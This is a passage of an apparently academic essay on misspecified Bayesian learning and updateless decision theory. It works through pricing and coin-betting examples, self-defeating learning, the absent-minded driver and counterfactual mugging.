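| Updater | 40 − 3.33 × price | 2, and 10 once in 36 rounds | 33.3 at 2, 6.7 at 10 | 34 at 2, 2 at 10 | 66.7 |

The first two sellers fit their own sales equally badly. Each is wrong by 8 units in every round, a divergence of 32 nats, yet the second earns more than three times as much as the first. The second seller underestimates demand at both prices, but this error happens to be harmless because the low price still looks better.

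The third seller gives every line in the model set the same weight. It therefore expects to earn 60 a round at the low price and 40 at the high one, so it always charges the low price, 2, which is the best. A seller that starts with the same prior but updates it also charges 2 at first. Sales of 34 then convince it that the line is close to 40 − 3 × price, and it switches to the worst price.

About 81 per cent of the lines in the model set favour the low price. A seller that picked one line at random and never revised it would therefore have about a four in five chance of earning more than the updater. It would also have a nearly one in five chance of earning 20 a round for ever, and its average over many such picks would be 58.9, compared with the updater's 66.7. By updating, the monopolist gives up 1.3 a round to avoid a possible loss of 48, which is worthwhile on average if its initial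 belief had more than one chance in 36 of favouring the high price.

Sellers that update end up at the same mixture of prices, whatever their priors, as long as each prior covers the whole model set. Updating therefore helps some sellers and hurts those whose priors had already led them to better prices.

### Self-defeating learning

The monopolist loses little by updating because its occasional sales at 10 keep correcting its beliefs. In *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018) studied agents whose learning makes their later evidence more misleading. Such an agent never revises its belief about its own ability but updates its belief about an outside circumstance, called the fundamental. The overconfident worker of the preceding section, who settled on an effort of 0.618, is such an agent. That effort earns her 1.43 a round after its cost, while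 the best effort, 1, would earn 1.5. If she had started with the correct return to effort and never revised it, she would have chosen the best effort even though she overrates her ability.

In one application, a manager overrates his own ability. When the team does worse than he expected, he concludes that his teammates are weak and delegates less to them. This lowers output further, which he takes as more evidence that they are weak.

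The feedback is easy to follow in their simplest specification, with a squared penalty. Average output is

ability + φ − (e − φ)²,

where φ is the fundamental and e is the agent's action. The best action equals φ. Let the true ability and the true φ both be 0, so that the best average output is 0 too. The agent is certain that its ability is 0.2, and it starts out nearly sure, correctly, that φ is 0. It considers only a range of φ narrow enough that a higher φ means higher output at any action it might choose. Outside such a range, two values of φ could explain the same output. Heidhues and colleagues exclude this by assuming that the penalty never grows as fast as the error itself.

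Suppose the agent keeps each action until its estimate of φ settles, then switches to the action that is best under the new estimate. It first chooses 0, expects an output of 0.2 and gets 0. Because it won't lower its estimate of its ability, it changes its estimate of φ to the value at which an ability of 0.2 and an action of 0 would produce an output of 0. This value solves 0.2 + φ − φ² = 0, which gives −0.171.

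| Stage | Action | Output it expects | Output it gets | New estimate of φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.171 |
| 2 | −0.171 | 0.029 | −0.029 | −0.226 |
| 3 | −0.226 | −0.026 | −0.051 | −0.251 |
| 4 | −0.251 | −0.051 | −0.063 | −0.263 |
| Limit | −0.276 | −0.076 | −0.076 | −0.276 |

Each time the agent changes its action, it expects output to improve, but output falls and it again attributes the shortfall to φ. The process stops only where expected and actual output agree, which happens when 0.2 + φ = −φ², at φ = −0.276. There the agent loses 0.076 a round. Heidhues and colleagues proved that, under regularity conditions, an agent that updates after every round rather than in stages converges to the corresponding limit with probability one.

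An agent that overrates its ability by the same 0.2 but never revises its initial belief about φ chooses 0 in every round and loses nothing, although its forecasts of output stay 0.2 too high. The updater's forecasts become right on average, but it acts on a false estimate of φ. More generally, an agent with a fixed estimate of φ does better than the updater if that estimate is within 0.276 of the truth, and worse if it is further away.

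Higher stakes make the updater's error larger, because a mistaken action does more damage and the updater needs a lower φ to explain it. If the penalty is 1.2(e − φ)² instead of (e − φ)², the updater settles 0.333 too low and loses 0.133 a round. If the penalty grew by about 0.9 for each unit of error, an updater that overrated its ability by 0.2 would settle about 2 units too low and lose about 1.8 a round, roughly nine times its original overconfidence.

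Underrating is much less harmful. An agent that underrates its ability by 0.2 gets better results than it expects and concludes that φ is higher than it is. It then chooses too high an action, which lowers output and limits how far it overestimates φ. Its estimate settles 0.171 too high, and it loses 0.029 a round. If it had to keep its action at 0, its estimate would rise further, to 0.276. Heidhues and colleagues proved that in this specification an underconfident agent's loss is always smaller than the amount by which it underrates itself.

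Updating can also cancel the locked error completely. Suppose output is (a + φ)e − e²/2, where e is the agent's effort, a its ability and φ its teammate's ability. The best effort is a + φ. Output data can't separate a from φ, so an agent that overrates a by 0.2 learns to underrate φ by 0.2 and still chooses the best effort. The frozen-belief agent, which also overrates a but has a correct φ, makes 0.2 too much effort and loses 0.02 a round. Heidhues and colleagues showed that the long-run action is optimal for every degree of misjudgement only when ability and the fundamental affect long-run choices through a single summary of both, as they do here through a + φ.

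An agent caught in self-defeating learning has little evidence of its error in its data. Once its action has settled, the noise it infers from its results has the same distribution as the true noise. It could detect the error by trying a second action, since it misjudges how output changes between actions, but it has no reason to keep trying one.

An overconfident agent may still leave the task altogether. In the worked case, a realistic agent earns 0 a round, which is more than the −0.05 from an outside option, so it stays. The overconfident agent comes to expect −0.076 and quits. Quitting is better than continuing with its settled action, but the agent gives up a task that could have earned it more than the outside option.

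Echenique and Li (2025), in *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning*, found the same asymmetry when one party holds the fixed belief and another does the work. An evaluator and a labour market have a fixed, wrong opinion of a worker's ability and learn how productive her effort is. If they overrate her, they blame disappointing results on unproductive effort. The evaluator then assesses her less closely, which weakens her incentives and lowers her results again, so even a small initial error can cause a large distortion. If they underrate her, they credit her good results to unusually productive effort. The evaluator then assesses her more closely, which makes her work harder and partly corrects their estimate of how productive her effort is. But if the market pays only for ability, she works harder than an equally able person whom it judges correctly, and earns less.

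The theory has some experimental support. *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* reports a laboratory test in which overconfident participants formed increasingly mistaken beliefs about the state of their environment. Letting them experiment and gather new information did not help, and in some cases it made matters worse.

### Scoring hypotheses by payoff

If the trouble is that Bayes' rule rewards likelihood when the agent wants money, the agent could score its hypotheses by money instead. Massari and Newton adapted a rule of this kind from machine learning. For each hypothesis, the agent works out the action it would take if it believed that hypothesis, and adds up what the action would have earned so far. In the form that their proof uses,

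weight of h after t rounds ∝ prior weight of h × exp(total payoff from acting on h).

In the guessing game, this multiplies the odds of 0.9 against 0.45 by e after each head and divides them by e after each tail. Heads come up with probability 0.7, so they outnumber tails in the long run, and the agent settles on 0.9 and earns 70 cents a flip. Massari and Newton call this steady state a misspecified Nash equilibrium. In it, each player takes the action that actually earns the most among those that are optimal under some hypothesis in the model set. The monopolist therefore always charges 2 and earns 68.

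The formal definition also divides each round's score by a normalising sum over the possible outcomes, but the proof leaves this sum out. The sum cancels in the guessing game but not with the 45-cent ticket, where including it would lead the agent to decline a good bet. So the result requires the definition without the sum.

Applying the rule also requires knowing what each recommended action would have earned. An agent guessing coin flips can work this out because it sees the flip whatever it guessed, but the monopolist sees only what it sells at the price it charges. If it assumed that the 34 units it sold at a price of 2 would also sell at 10, it would estimate that the higher price earns 340 a round. It would have to charge 10 from time to time to find out that the true figure is 20.

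Even where the rule works, the weights it produces are suited to only one decision. With flips of the same fair coin, an agent using the rule moves towards 0.25 if tickets cost 55 cents and towards 0.6 if they cost 45. If the two prices come up equally often, acting on either hypothesis earns nothing on average, so the rule doesn't tend to move the agent towards either. Likelihood doesn't depend on the agent's goals, so the agent can use the same fitted belief for decisions it hasn't met yet, though the belief sometimes works badly there.

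Massari and Newton also consider a population in which people with higher payoffs leave more successors. If Bayes' rule leads the population to an equilibrium that is not a misspecified Nash equilibrium, a few newcomers who use a payoff-based rule can earn more and multiply.

### Which false models survive

In Fudenberg and Lanzani's *Which misspecifications persist?* (2020), people use Bayes' rule, and model sets whose users earn more become more common. In each generation, people inherit a model set, find the hypotheses in it that best fit the previous generation's data, and choose the best action under those hypotheses. Fudenberg and Lanzani then introduce a few mutants with a wider model set and ask whether the population returns to its old behaviour.

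A wider set of models always fits at least as well. If it fits no better, the old behaviour can continue, so a self-confirming equilibrium resists every mutation, however much people lose by never trying other actions. If it does fit better, whether it spreads depends on how the mutants then act, and they may do worse than before.

A version of the monopolist's problem shows both outcomes. The seller again considers intercepts from 33 to 40, but slopes only up to 10/3 instead of 3.5. This gives a continuum of equilibria, in which the share of rounds at the high price ranges from 1/36 to 1/8. In all of them, the seller believes that demand is 40 − 3.33 × price. Mutants also consider slightly higher intercepts and slopes.

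At a share of 1/36, the old model mainly fails to explain the high sales at the low price. The mutants fit these sales by raising the intercept, which makes the high price look better to them, so they charge 10, earn 20 a round and die out. At any share above about 0.029, the old model mainly fails to explain the low sales at the high price. The mutants then raise the slope, charge 2, earn 68 and spread. The false model therefore persists only where it reduces earnings slightly, in a narrow band of equilibria where the seller earns about 66.6 or more. The equilibrium that selection removes at the far end earns only 62.

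The result depends on where the model set ends. With slopes up to 3.5, as in the table of sellers, the only equilibrium share is again 1/36. But mutants who allow for slightly higher intercepts can now also raise their estimate of the slope, by a third as much as the intercept. This makes the low price look better, so they earn 68 and the equilibrium does not survive.

Mutants can also change a population without earning more themselves. If their new action generates informative data, users of the old model may learn from the data that another action is better. Fudenberg and Lanzani expect false models to last longer in closed groups of similar people for a similar reason. People with different preferences try different actions, and their more varied data make a wider model less likely to mislead its users.

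Such comparisons depend on the decision, just as the ranking of 0.6 and 0.25 depended on the price of the ticket. In *Welfare Comparisons for Biased Learning*, Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2024) looked for rankings that hold across all decisions. They call one learning bias more harmful than another if it leads to lower average payoffs in every decision problem, where the average uses the true distribution of signals. For an agent that sees a single signal, they compare the beliefs that each possible signal produces under the two biases. For an agent that sees many, they use an index of how fast its beliefs converge. The two rankings can disagree, and with many signals some large biases are less harmful than others that are vanishingly small.

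### When circumstances vary or other players respond

A frozen belief also can't adjust to different coins, a weakness that doesn't show up in the examples with a single coin. Suppose that half the coins an agent meets are fair and half land heads with chance 0.2, and that it flips each coin many times. Tickets cost 45 cents. An updater with the model set {0.25, 0.6} settles on 0.6 for the fair coins and buys, and settles on 0.25 for the others and declines. It gains 2.5 cents a flip on average. An agent frozen on 0.25 gains nothing, and one frozen on 0.6 loses 10 cents. Neither hypothesis is true of any coin, but at this price the updater profits from switching between them. At 55 cents, though, it loses 2.5 cents a flip on average, while the agent frozen on 0.25 again breaks even.

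*Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) studies how an agent with a false model can earn more in a game than one with the correct model. This never happens in a decision problem with a single agent, because an agent with the correct model learns to take the best action. But in a game, other players respond to an agent's mistakes, and their responses may benefit the agent.

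Suppose firms compete in pairs by choosing quantities, and the price minus the unit cost is 12 minus the pair's total output. Two firms that know this each produce 4 and earn 16. A few firms then enter that believe each extra unit lowers the price by half as much as it really does. They estimate the rest of the demand curve from prices and produce 6 against established firms. The established firms recognise them and cut their own output to 3, so the entrants earn 18. If firms couldn't tell which kind of rival they faced, the entrants could not earn more than firms with the correct model.

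In that game, entrants would do as well with one fixed false belief as with a flexible model. He and Libgober asked when a flexible model would do better. In one of their examples, players face either of two games with equal probability and don't know which. Those with the correct model work out which game it is from the results and earn 0.3 in one and 0.4 in the other, an average of 0.35. No entrant with a single fixed belief can average more than 0.325, because a belief that works well in one game does badly in the other.

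When players respond to one another, an entrant that updates within a false model can do better than one with any fixed belief or with the true model. Suppose the entrant considers two false hypotheses. Both imply that its results depend only on its own action, but they differ about which action is best. In each game, its results match one hypothesis exactly and contradict the other, so it learns which to act on. It earns 0.3 in the first game and 0.5 in the second, an average of 0.4.

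How well people do with a false model may also depend on how many others use it. In another of their examples, two players each invest 1 or 2 units. Average productivity equals the total invested, and a player earns her investment times productivity, less 5.5 if she invests 2. Each player does better by investing 1, whatever the other does, but both would earn more if both invested 2 than if both invested 1. Players with a false model think productivity is b times the total, minus 6, and estimate b from their results.

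When nearly everyone has the correct model, the few players with the false model mostly meet opponents who invest 1. They estimate b at 3, invest 2 and earn 0.5, while everyone else earns 2. When nearly everyone has the false model, these players mostly meet one another and invest 2. They now estimate b at 2.5, low enough that they invest only 1 against the rare opponent with the correct model but high enough that they still invest 2 against each other. They earn 2.5, and the players with the correct model earn 2.

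## An updateless agent still learns when payoffs stay within one branch

An agent with a fixed evaluation prior can still learn. Over ten flips of the coin, the updateless agent bought the ticket exactly when the updater did. In online debates about updateless decision theory, defenders describe learning as responding to information in the way the agent's earlier self would have wanted. Some critics accept this and object only that the prior also determines which information the agent will respond to. In many problems the agent responds exactly as an updater would, which can be shown in a few lines of algebra.

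### One run at a time

In the ten-flip bet, let f be a policy, r a run of flips and θ a hypothesis. The agent gives θ the fixed weight w(θ), the run has probability L_θ(r) under θ, and u(a, θ) is the average payoff of action a if θ is true. The value of the policy is

V(f) = the sum over θ of w(θ) × [the sum over r of L_θ(r) × u(f(r), θ)].

The order of addition makes no difference, so the agent can also group the terms by run:

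V(f) = the sum over r of [the sum over θ of w(θ) × L_θ(r) × u(f(r), θ)].

Each bracket now contains only one of the policy's actions, the one it takes after that run, so the agent can maximise the brackets separately. The product w(θ) × L_θ(r) is the numerator of Bayes' rule. An updater would divide it by the probability of the run under the prior, but the agent's action does not affect that probability, so the division does not change which action is best. After every run, the best policy therefore prescribes the action an updater would take.

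For the run H T T H H T H T T H, the prior times the likelihood is 0.5 × 0.000796 = 0.000398 for the hypothesis 0.6 and 0.5 × 0.000232 = 0.000116 for 0.25. A 45-cent ticket gains 15 cents on average under 0.6 and loses 20 under 0.25. Buying after this run therefore adds 0.000398 × 15 − 0.000116 × 20 ≈ 0.0037 cents to the value of the policy, and declining adds nothing. The updater divides by 0.000514, the run's probability under the prior, and expects to gain 7.1 cents, so both agents buy. The number of possible policies has 309 digits, but the updateless agent can find the best one by making 1,024 separate choices, one for each possible run of ten tosses.

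Brown (1976), in *Conditionalization and Expected Utility*, proved a closely related theorem, which *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) sets out in full. An agent knows that she will learn which of several mutually exclusive propositions is true and will then choose whatever action looks best by her new credences. By her present credences, planning to conditionalize does at least as well as planning to follow any other rule for revising them, and for some choices it does better. Never changing her credences counts as one of those other rules, so the theorem covers the frozen-belief agent. In the coin bet, conditionalizing gains 5.5 cents and keeping the same credences gains nothing.

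Brown's proof uses the same regrouping and compares the rules by the agent's own credences, so it gives no guarantee when those credences exclude the truth.

Greaves and Wallace later adapted the proof to agents that want accurate credences instead of money. Their version requires a measure of accuracy under which an agent always expects its own credences to be the most accurate. The logarithmic score has this property, which is why the best function in Dai's urn example reproduced Bayesian prediction.

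### When actions affect later data

Now suppose the agent sees a flip only if it buys the ticket, there are two rounds, and each ticket costs 44 cents. A ticket gains 16 cents on average under 0.6 and loses 19 under 0.25, so a single ticket loses 1.5 cents on average under the prior. The agent plans the second round first, choosing separately for each possible history.

| First round | w × L for 0.6 | w × L for 0.25 | What a second ticket adds | Second choice |
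|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought, heads | 0.300 | 0.125 | +2.425 cents | Buy |
| Bought, tails | 0.200 | 0.375 | −3.925 cents | Decline |
| Declined | 0.500 | 0.500 | −1.5 cents | Decline |

It then includes these choices in the total and considers the first round. Buying the first ticket costs 1.5 cents on average but allows the agent to gain the 2.425 cents after heads, so the best policy includes buying it and is worth 0.925 cents. An updater with foresight does the same. A short-sighted updater, which considers only the current round, declines the first ticket, sees no outcome and declines again.

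The procedure works for any finite number of rounds. Under each hypothesis, the probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of its observations, each given the actions before it. The agent's own choices add no factor because the policy fixes them. The agent finds the best last-round action for each history, uses the resulting values to choose actions in the round before, and repeats this back to the first round.

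Economists write the same calculation as a recursive equation, which Esponda and colleagues use for a misspecified learner:

W(μ) = the maximum over actions x of the average of [payoff from x and y + β × W(μ′)].

Here μ is the learner's current belief, y is the consequence it forecasts from μ and x, μ′ is its belief after seeing y, and β is the discount factor, the weight it gives the next round relative to this one. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (Jin, 2026) has the learner choose a whole policy, as an updateless agent does. By standard dynamic programming, an optimal policy exists and depends on the history only through the posterior. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) proves a similar result for planning when the agent cannot observe the full state of the world. An optimal policy over beliefs, applied to the belief each history produces, is also optimal over histories.

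An observer therefore could not tell from the agent's choices alone whether it updates or follows a policy it chose at the start.

### What the equivalence needs

Payoffs must depend only on what happens in the same history. In the coin bet, a ticket's payoff depends on the eleventh flip and on whether the agent bought after the run that occurred. If the seller instead set the price after five heads based on what the agent would have done after four, one bracket would contain two of the policy's actions, and the agent could no longer choose them separately.

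The history must also have positive probability under the prior. Both coin hypotheses allow every run of heads and tails, but neither allows the coin to land on its edge. If it did, the bracket would be zero for every action, so all actions would be equally good under the evaluation prior, and an updater would have to divide by zero. Esponda and colleagues exclude this by assuming that the agent's model can generate every observation that actually occurs.

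A history may also have probability zero because the agent's policy never leads to it. An agent that buys the first of the two 44-cent tickets never reaches the history in which it declined, so it loses nothing by planning a bad action there. An updating agent would still have a best action for that history, but this difference never affects behaviour.

The agent must remember whatever part of its history bears on the choice. For the coin bet, the number of heads is enough. The agent must also be able to work out what to do under the best policy. Memory and computation raise harder problems than the other two conditions.

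### Agents that forget

The two agents can still act alike when they forget some of the flips. If the agent in the coin bet remembers only the tenth flip, its policy covers just two cases, and by the calculation above it buys after heads and declines after tails. An updater that conditions only on the tenth flip does the same. Both now expect 2 cents instead of 5.5.

The problem arises when an agent forgets something it has already acted on. Suppose it sees a fair coin land and can either take $2 at once or go on. If it goes on, it forgets the result, then wins $3 if it guesses the result correctly. One of the best plans is to take the $2 after heads, go on after tails and always guess tails, which earns $2.50 on average. But when the coin lands heads, the agent would rather go on and guess heads for $3. If it changes its plan then, it will not remember the change when it guesses, and it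 has to make the same guess after either result.

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, discuss an example with this structure. An agent has perfect recall if any two histories it cannot tell apart contain the same sequence of its own decision points and actions. They cite a well-known result that, with perfect recall, a plan is optimal at the start if and only if the agent never reaches a point where it finds a better plan for the remainder. Without perfect recall, either direction of this equivalence can fail. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016) reports that the equivalence survives in a class of games where every lapse of memory can be traced to the player forgetting one of her own actions.

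Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example is a driver who cannot tell two motorway exits apart or remember whether he has already passed one. He gets 0 if he leaves at the first, 4 at the second and 1 if he passes both. If he continues with probability p at each exit, his expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The best probability of continuing, p, is 2/3, which gives an expected payoff of 4/3. The payoff formula has a squared term because the same instruction applies twice in one history. Under this plan he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two thirds of the time, so at an exit he gives credence 0.6 to being at the first. If he then chooses a single p for the rest of the trip, the best value is 1/3. The only plan he would not want to revise in this way is to leave with probability 5/9 at each exit, which has an expected payoff of about 1.19.

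Piccione and Rubinstein call this a paradox, though they regard commitment to the best initial plan as obviously the right rule. Aumann, Hart and Perry disagree in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, arguing that the considerations when planning and on the road differ but do not conflict. Piccione and Rubinstein also consider a driver who treats his behaviour at the other exit as fixed. If he follows the best plan, leaving and continuing are then both worth 1.6, so he has no reason to deviate. They prove that every optimal plan passes this weaker test.

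Worse plans can pass it too. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the plans that pass correspond to points where the first-order conditions for a maximum hold, and such a point need not be the highest. Finding the best plan overall is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it quickly in every case.

Designers might want AI agents to forget. A safety test in a simulation works only if the agent cannot tell it from real use, so the agent must forget earlier tests. A medical system might have to delete the records of patients it has turned down. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) argues that an AI agent that forgets should judge an action by its effect on the value of the whole plan from the start, which is the updateless standard. For such agents, the choice between updating and following a policy matters even when payoffs stay within one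 branch.

### Nobody can write out the whole policy

In McAllister's formula, the agent evaluates every mapping from inputs to outputs before the first input arrives. With 100 flips, a single mapping has about 10^30 entries, so no physical agent could do this.

An approximately optimal policy could be badly wrong on the histories that actually occur, especially if the agent is misspecified, because its prior makes those histories very unlikely. Suppose the model set is {0.25, 0.6} and the agent may buy a 45-cent ticket after 1,000 flips. A fair coin gives between 490 and 510 heads about half the time, but under the agent's prior this has a probability of about three in a billion. Buying after those runs therefore adds less than a ten-millionth of a cent to the policy's value, so an agent that accepted any plan within a millionth of a cent of the best could decline after all of them. An agent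 that updated on such a run would expect to gain almost 15 cents by buying.

But if payoffs stay within one history and an updateless agent remembers that history, it can postpone the calculation until after the flips and then work out only the entry for the run that occurred. It compares actions within one bracket, where the tiny probability of the run is a common factor and drops out. If its actions affect later data, it must look ahead over possible futures, as an updater with foresight must, but it can ignore every history that is no longer possible. Bayes' rule then simplifies the calculation, because the agent can carry forward the odds instead of the whole record.

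*Generalized Thompson Sampling for Sequential Decision-Making and Causal Inference* (2013) describes a similar contrast. An agent that can compute the best policy has it from the start, while one that cannot is uncertain which policy is best and can refine its choice as it goes along.

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, an essay on updateless decision theory, raises a different difficulty, which it calls a size problem. To plan for its own later beliefs, an agent needs a prior that covers every form those beliefs might take, and they may be as large as the prior or larger. Postponing the calculation does not help, because a hypothesis that the agent could not express at the start has no prior weight to multiply. The updater in Berk's theorem is also limited to the model set it began with, so the size problem is no reason to prefer that updater.

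### The same path, with the same mistakes

The algebra doesn't involve the true process, so it holds whether or not the model set contains it. Suppose an updateless agent starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the chance of heads is 0.25 rather than 0.6, and the coin is actually fair. On a typical run it declines 45-cent tickets for about 40 flips and then starts to buy them, as an updater with the same prior does. This matches the rate of learning that Berk's theorem implies. At 55 cents, both agents eventually buy every ticket and lose an average of 5 cents a flip. If the updateless agent considers only 0.25 and 0.75, it keeps switching between betting on heads and betting on tails forever.

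The updateless agent also behaves like the updating one when updating does harm. An updateless seller that gives every permitted demand line the same weight ends up charging 10 about once in 36 rounds, as the updating seller does, and earns less than the seller that kept the same prior and never responded to its sales. Planning ahead does not change that share. For any mix of prices that includes the low one, a single line fits best, so the seller becomes nearly certain of that line and expects almost no gain from experiments. If it has only ever charged 10, several lines fit equally well, but the best price is 2 under all of them.

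An updateless agent that values future rounds behaves like a forward-looking updater, so only some learning theorems apply to it. When actions do not affect the data, foresight is irrelevant and Berk's theorem applies directly. When actions do affect the data, the convergence theorem in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* extends to forward-looking players under weak identification. Esponda and colleagues' method of tracking action shares covers any rule that maps beliefs to actions and satisfies a mild continuity condition, which the forward-looking optimum does. *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2020) also allows for patient agents in its results on which actions can last.

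Jin's theorem also applies to forward-looking agents, and it narrows the outcome when many hypotheses tie. Suppose a worker sees poor results and considers values between 0 and 1 for both her ability and her circumstances. Her results fit perfectly if her ability is zero, whatever her circumstances, or if both quantities equal one particular value at which they cancel out. The first explanation covers a whole line of hypotheses, while the second covers a single point. As data accumulate, only hypotheses with ever smaller misfits survive. The area of surviving hypotheses around the point shrinks in proportion to the misfit allowed, but the area around the line shrinks only with its square root. The posterior therefore concentrates on the line, and she blames her ability. Jin calls the number that governs this shrinkage the local learning coefficient and proves that any action a forward-looking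 agent settles on must be a best reply to beliefs with the smallest coefficient. An updateless worker with the same prior would come to act on the same explanation.

Other results do not carry over without further argument. *Dynamics and Contracts for an Agent with Misspecified Beliefs* (2024) proves that action shares converge to a Berk–Nash equilibrium whenever there are two actions, but its proof assumes a short-sighted learner. Dai and colleagues found the endless swings in Thompson sampling, which is generally not the best policy under any fixed prior.

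An agent's patience matters more when its actions affect its next situation as well as its beliefs. In this setting, *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2015) proves that stable behaviour is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if the agent is impatient enough. For a more patient agent, the result also requires that the agent expects to learn nothing more. Otherwise it may keep choosing a safe action that appears in no Berk–Nash equilibrium.

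Suppose a door is either unlocked or locked for good, and a patient agent gives each possibility a credence of one half. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, the agent would act on a fixed belief, treat every attempt as a new even chance, and expect to get in eventually. An updater knows that one failure would show the door to be locked, so it may reasonably decide that an attempt isn't worth making. The updateless agent makes the same decision because it assigns its weights to whole hypotheses, and every attempt fails under the "locked" hypothesis.

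## When payoffs cross branches, the prior's weights stay

The updateless agent can choose differently from the updater when a payoff in one history depends on what the agent would do in another. The best-known case comes from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009).

### Paying for a coin that landed the wrong way

Omega, a being that predicts people perfectly and never lies, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100 and gives nothing back. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 after tails. The agent hears about the arrangement only after the coin has landed tails. Nesov rules out the easy reasons to pay by stipulating that Omega will never come back, that the agent could not have bound itself by contract beforehand, and that the agent doesn't care about any parallel world where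 the coin landed heads.

An updater refuses. Its credence in heads is now zero, so paying simply costs $100. An updateless agent ranks policies by the probabilities it had before the toss, which give

value of paying = 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

Refusing is worth nothing, so the updateless agent pays.

One reader replied to Nesov's post with an argument for paying. Suppose the coin lands heads and Omega tells the agent that it would have given it $10,000, but foresaw that the agent would refuse to pay on tails. The agent would then wish it were the sort that pays, and the only way to be that sort is to pay when tails comes up. Another reader objected that the coin has already landed, so nothing the agent does now makes the $10,000 more likely. The two readers agree on the facts but disagree about whether a possibility that has been ruled out should still count.

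### Where the regrouping fails

With the coin tickets, each bracket contained only one of the policy's actions. Now let r be the history the agent is in and s some other history, and suppose the payoff in s also depends on f(r), what the policy does after r. The terms that contain f(r) are then

[sum over θ of w(θ) × L_θ(r) × u(f(r), θ)] + [sum over θ of w(θ) × L_θ(s) × u(f(s), f(r), θ)].

The weights in the left-hand bracket are the updater's weights after r, apart from a common factor. In the right-hand bracket, the prior weight w(θ) is multiplied by the likelihood of s, a history that didn't happen. The likelihood of r doesn't appear there, so a hypothesis that r has all but refuted still has its full prior weight. In counterfactual mugging, the left-hand bracket is −0.5 × $100 and the right-hand one is 0.5 × $10,000.

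More evidence can make things worse, because the longer the agent's history, the less weight its prior gives to losses there. Under an even prior on heads probabilities of 0.25 and 0.6, one particular run of 100 flips, half of them heads, has a probability of about 5 × 10^−32. Suppose another branch has prior probability one half, and the payoff there depends on what the agent does after exactly that run. By its prior, the agent should give up a million dollars after the run to gain a cent in the other branch.

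A cross-branch payoff doesn't always stop the agent from learning, though. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) give a version of the mugging in which the agent has a uniform prior over the coin's chance of heads. Omega shows the agent some demonstration flips, then makes the official one. After heads, Omega asks for $10, and after tails it pays $100 if it predicts that the agent would have paid.

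If Omega bases its prediction on what the agent would do after the same demonstration flips, both branches contain those flips, so the evidence changes the weight of both. After eight heads in eight flips, the chance of another head is 0.9, and paying is worth 0.1 × $100 − 0.9 × $10 = $1. After ten heads in ten flips, the chance is 11/12, so paying loses 83 cents on average and the agent refuses. If Omega instead averages over all the demonstration flips the agent might have seen, the flips don't affect the decision, and the agent weighs $10 against $100 at even odds even after a thousand heads in a row.

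So the updateless agent responds to evidence exactly when the predictor does. Demski and colleagues generalise this by splitting the expected value of a choice into branches. The agent acts like an updater in a branch if its choice there has a negligible effect on the payoffs in other branches and on the probability of each branch. Payoffs prevent learning when they link histories containing different evidence.

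### A constructed example: the predictor and the fair coin

A constructed example shows how large the loss can be when the model set is false. The coin is fair, but the agent considers only two chances of heads, 0.25 and 0.6, with prior odds of 99 to 1 on 0.25. Each period the coin is flipped once and the agent may pay 1. A predictor knows the coin's true chance of heads and the agent's whole policy. If the chance is 0.25 and the policy pays whenever more than 41.8 per cent of the flips so far are heads, the predictor puts 0.1 a period into an account that the agent cannot inspect. Otherwise it puts in nothing.

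Because 41.8 per cent is the dividing line between the two hypotheses, the predictor demands payment on exactly the records that favour 0.6 and rewards payment only if 0.25 is true.

Two policies are worth considering: never paying, and paying on just the records that the predictor cares about. If the chance of heads is 0.25, such records soon become rare. The agent makes about three payments in all, mostly in the first 20 periods, and gains 0.1 a period for ever. If the chance is 0.6, nearly every record calls for payment, and the agent loses about 1 a period. In the long run, then, the updateless agent compares

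0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099 with 0.01 × 1 = 0.01.

The updateless agent adopts the paying policy, which is worth 0.089 a period under its prior. But the coin is fair, so the share of heads settles at one half. The agent pays in practically every period and never receives anything. After a typical run of 1,000 flips, an updater's odds that the probability of heads is 0.25 are less than one in 10^51, but the updateless agent still gives the reward its original weight of 0.99 and keeps paying.

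| Agent | What it does | Long-run result per period if the chance is 0.25 | If it is 0.6 | If the coin is fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updateless agent | Pays whenever heads exceed 41.8 per cent | +0.1 | −1 | −1 |
| Updater that thinks its payment cannot affect the prediction | Never pays | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent that repeats the comparison with updated odds | Pays on those records until its odds on 0.25 fall below 10 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

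The agent in the last row treats each payment as a choice of policy but weighs the policies by its current beliefs. It breaks even at odds of 10 to 1, because the reward is a tenth of the payment. On the typical path, the odds fall from 99 to 1 to 10 to 1 after about 19 flips (ln 9.9 divided by 0.1234). The agent then stops paying, and its earlier payments earn no reward, because a policy that stops doesn't meet the predictor's condition even when the chance is 0.25. It would not have started paying if it had foreseen that it would stop.

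The updateless agent still takes the flips into account. If a seller also offered it 45-cent tickets on the same coin, it would eventually bet on heads as if the chance were 0.6, while paying for a reward that exists only if the chance is 0.25. These choices don't conflict under its evaluation prior, because the ticket and the predictor contribute separate terms to the value of its policy.

The agent would also pay for ever if the chance were really 0.6, which is in its model set, so the loss can occur without a false model set. But its prior allowed for that case. If the agent met many such coins and 99 in 100 of them had a chance of 0.25, paying would earn 0.089 a period on average and refusing would earn nothing, so paying would be a good policy despite the loss on the hundredth coin. If the coins are fair, no gains on other coins offset the loss. Paying is the better policy only if more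 than ten in eleven of the coins have a chance of 0.25, and no number of flips of this coin can make the agent reconsider whether they do.

### The same coin every week

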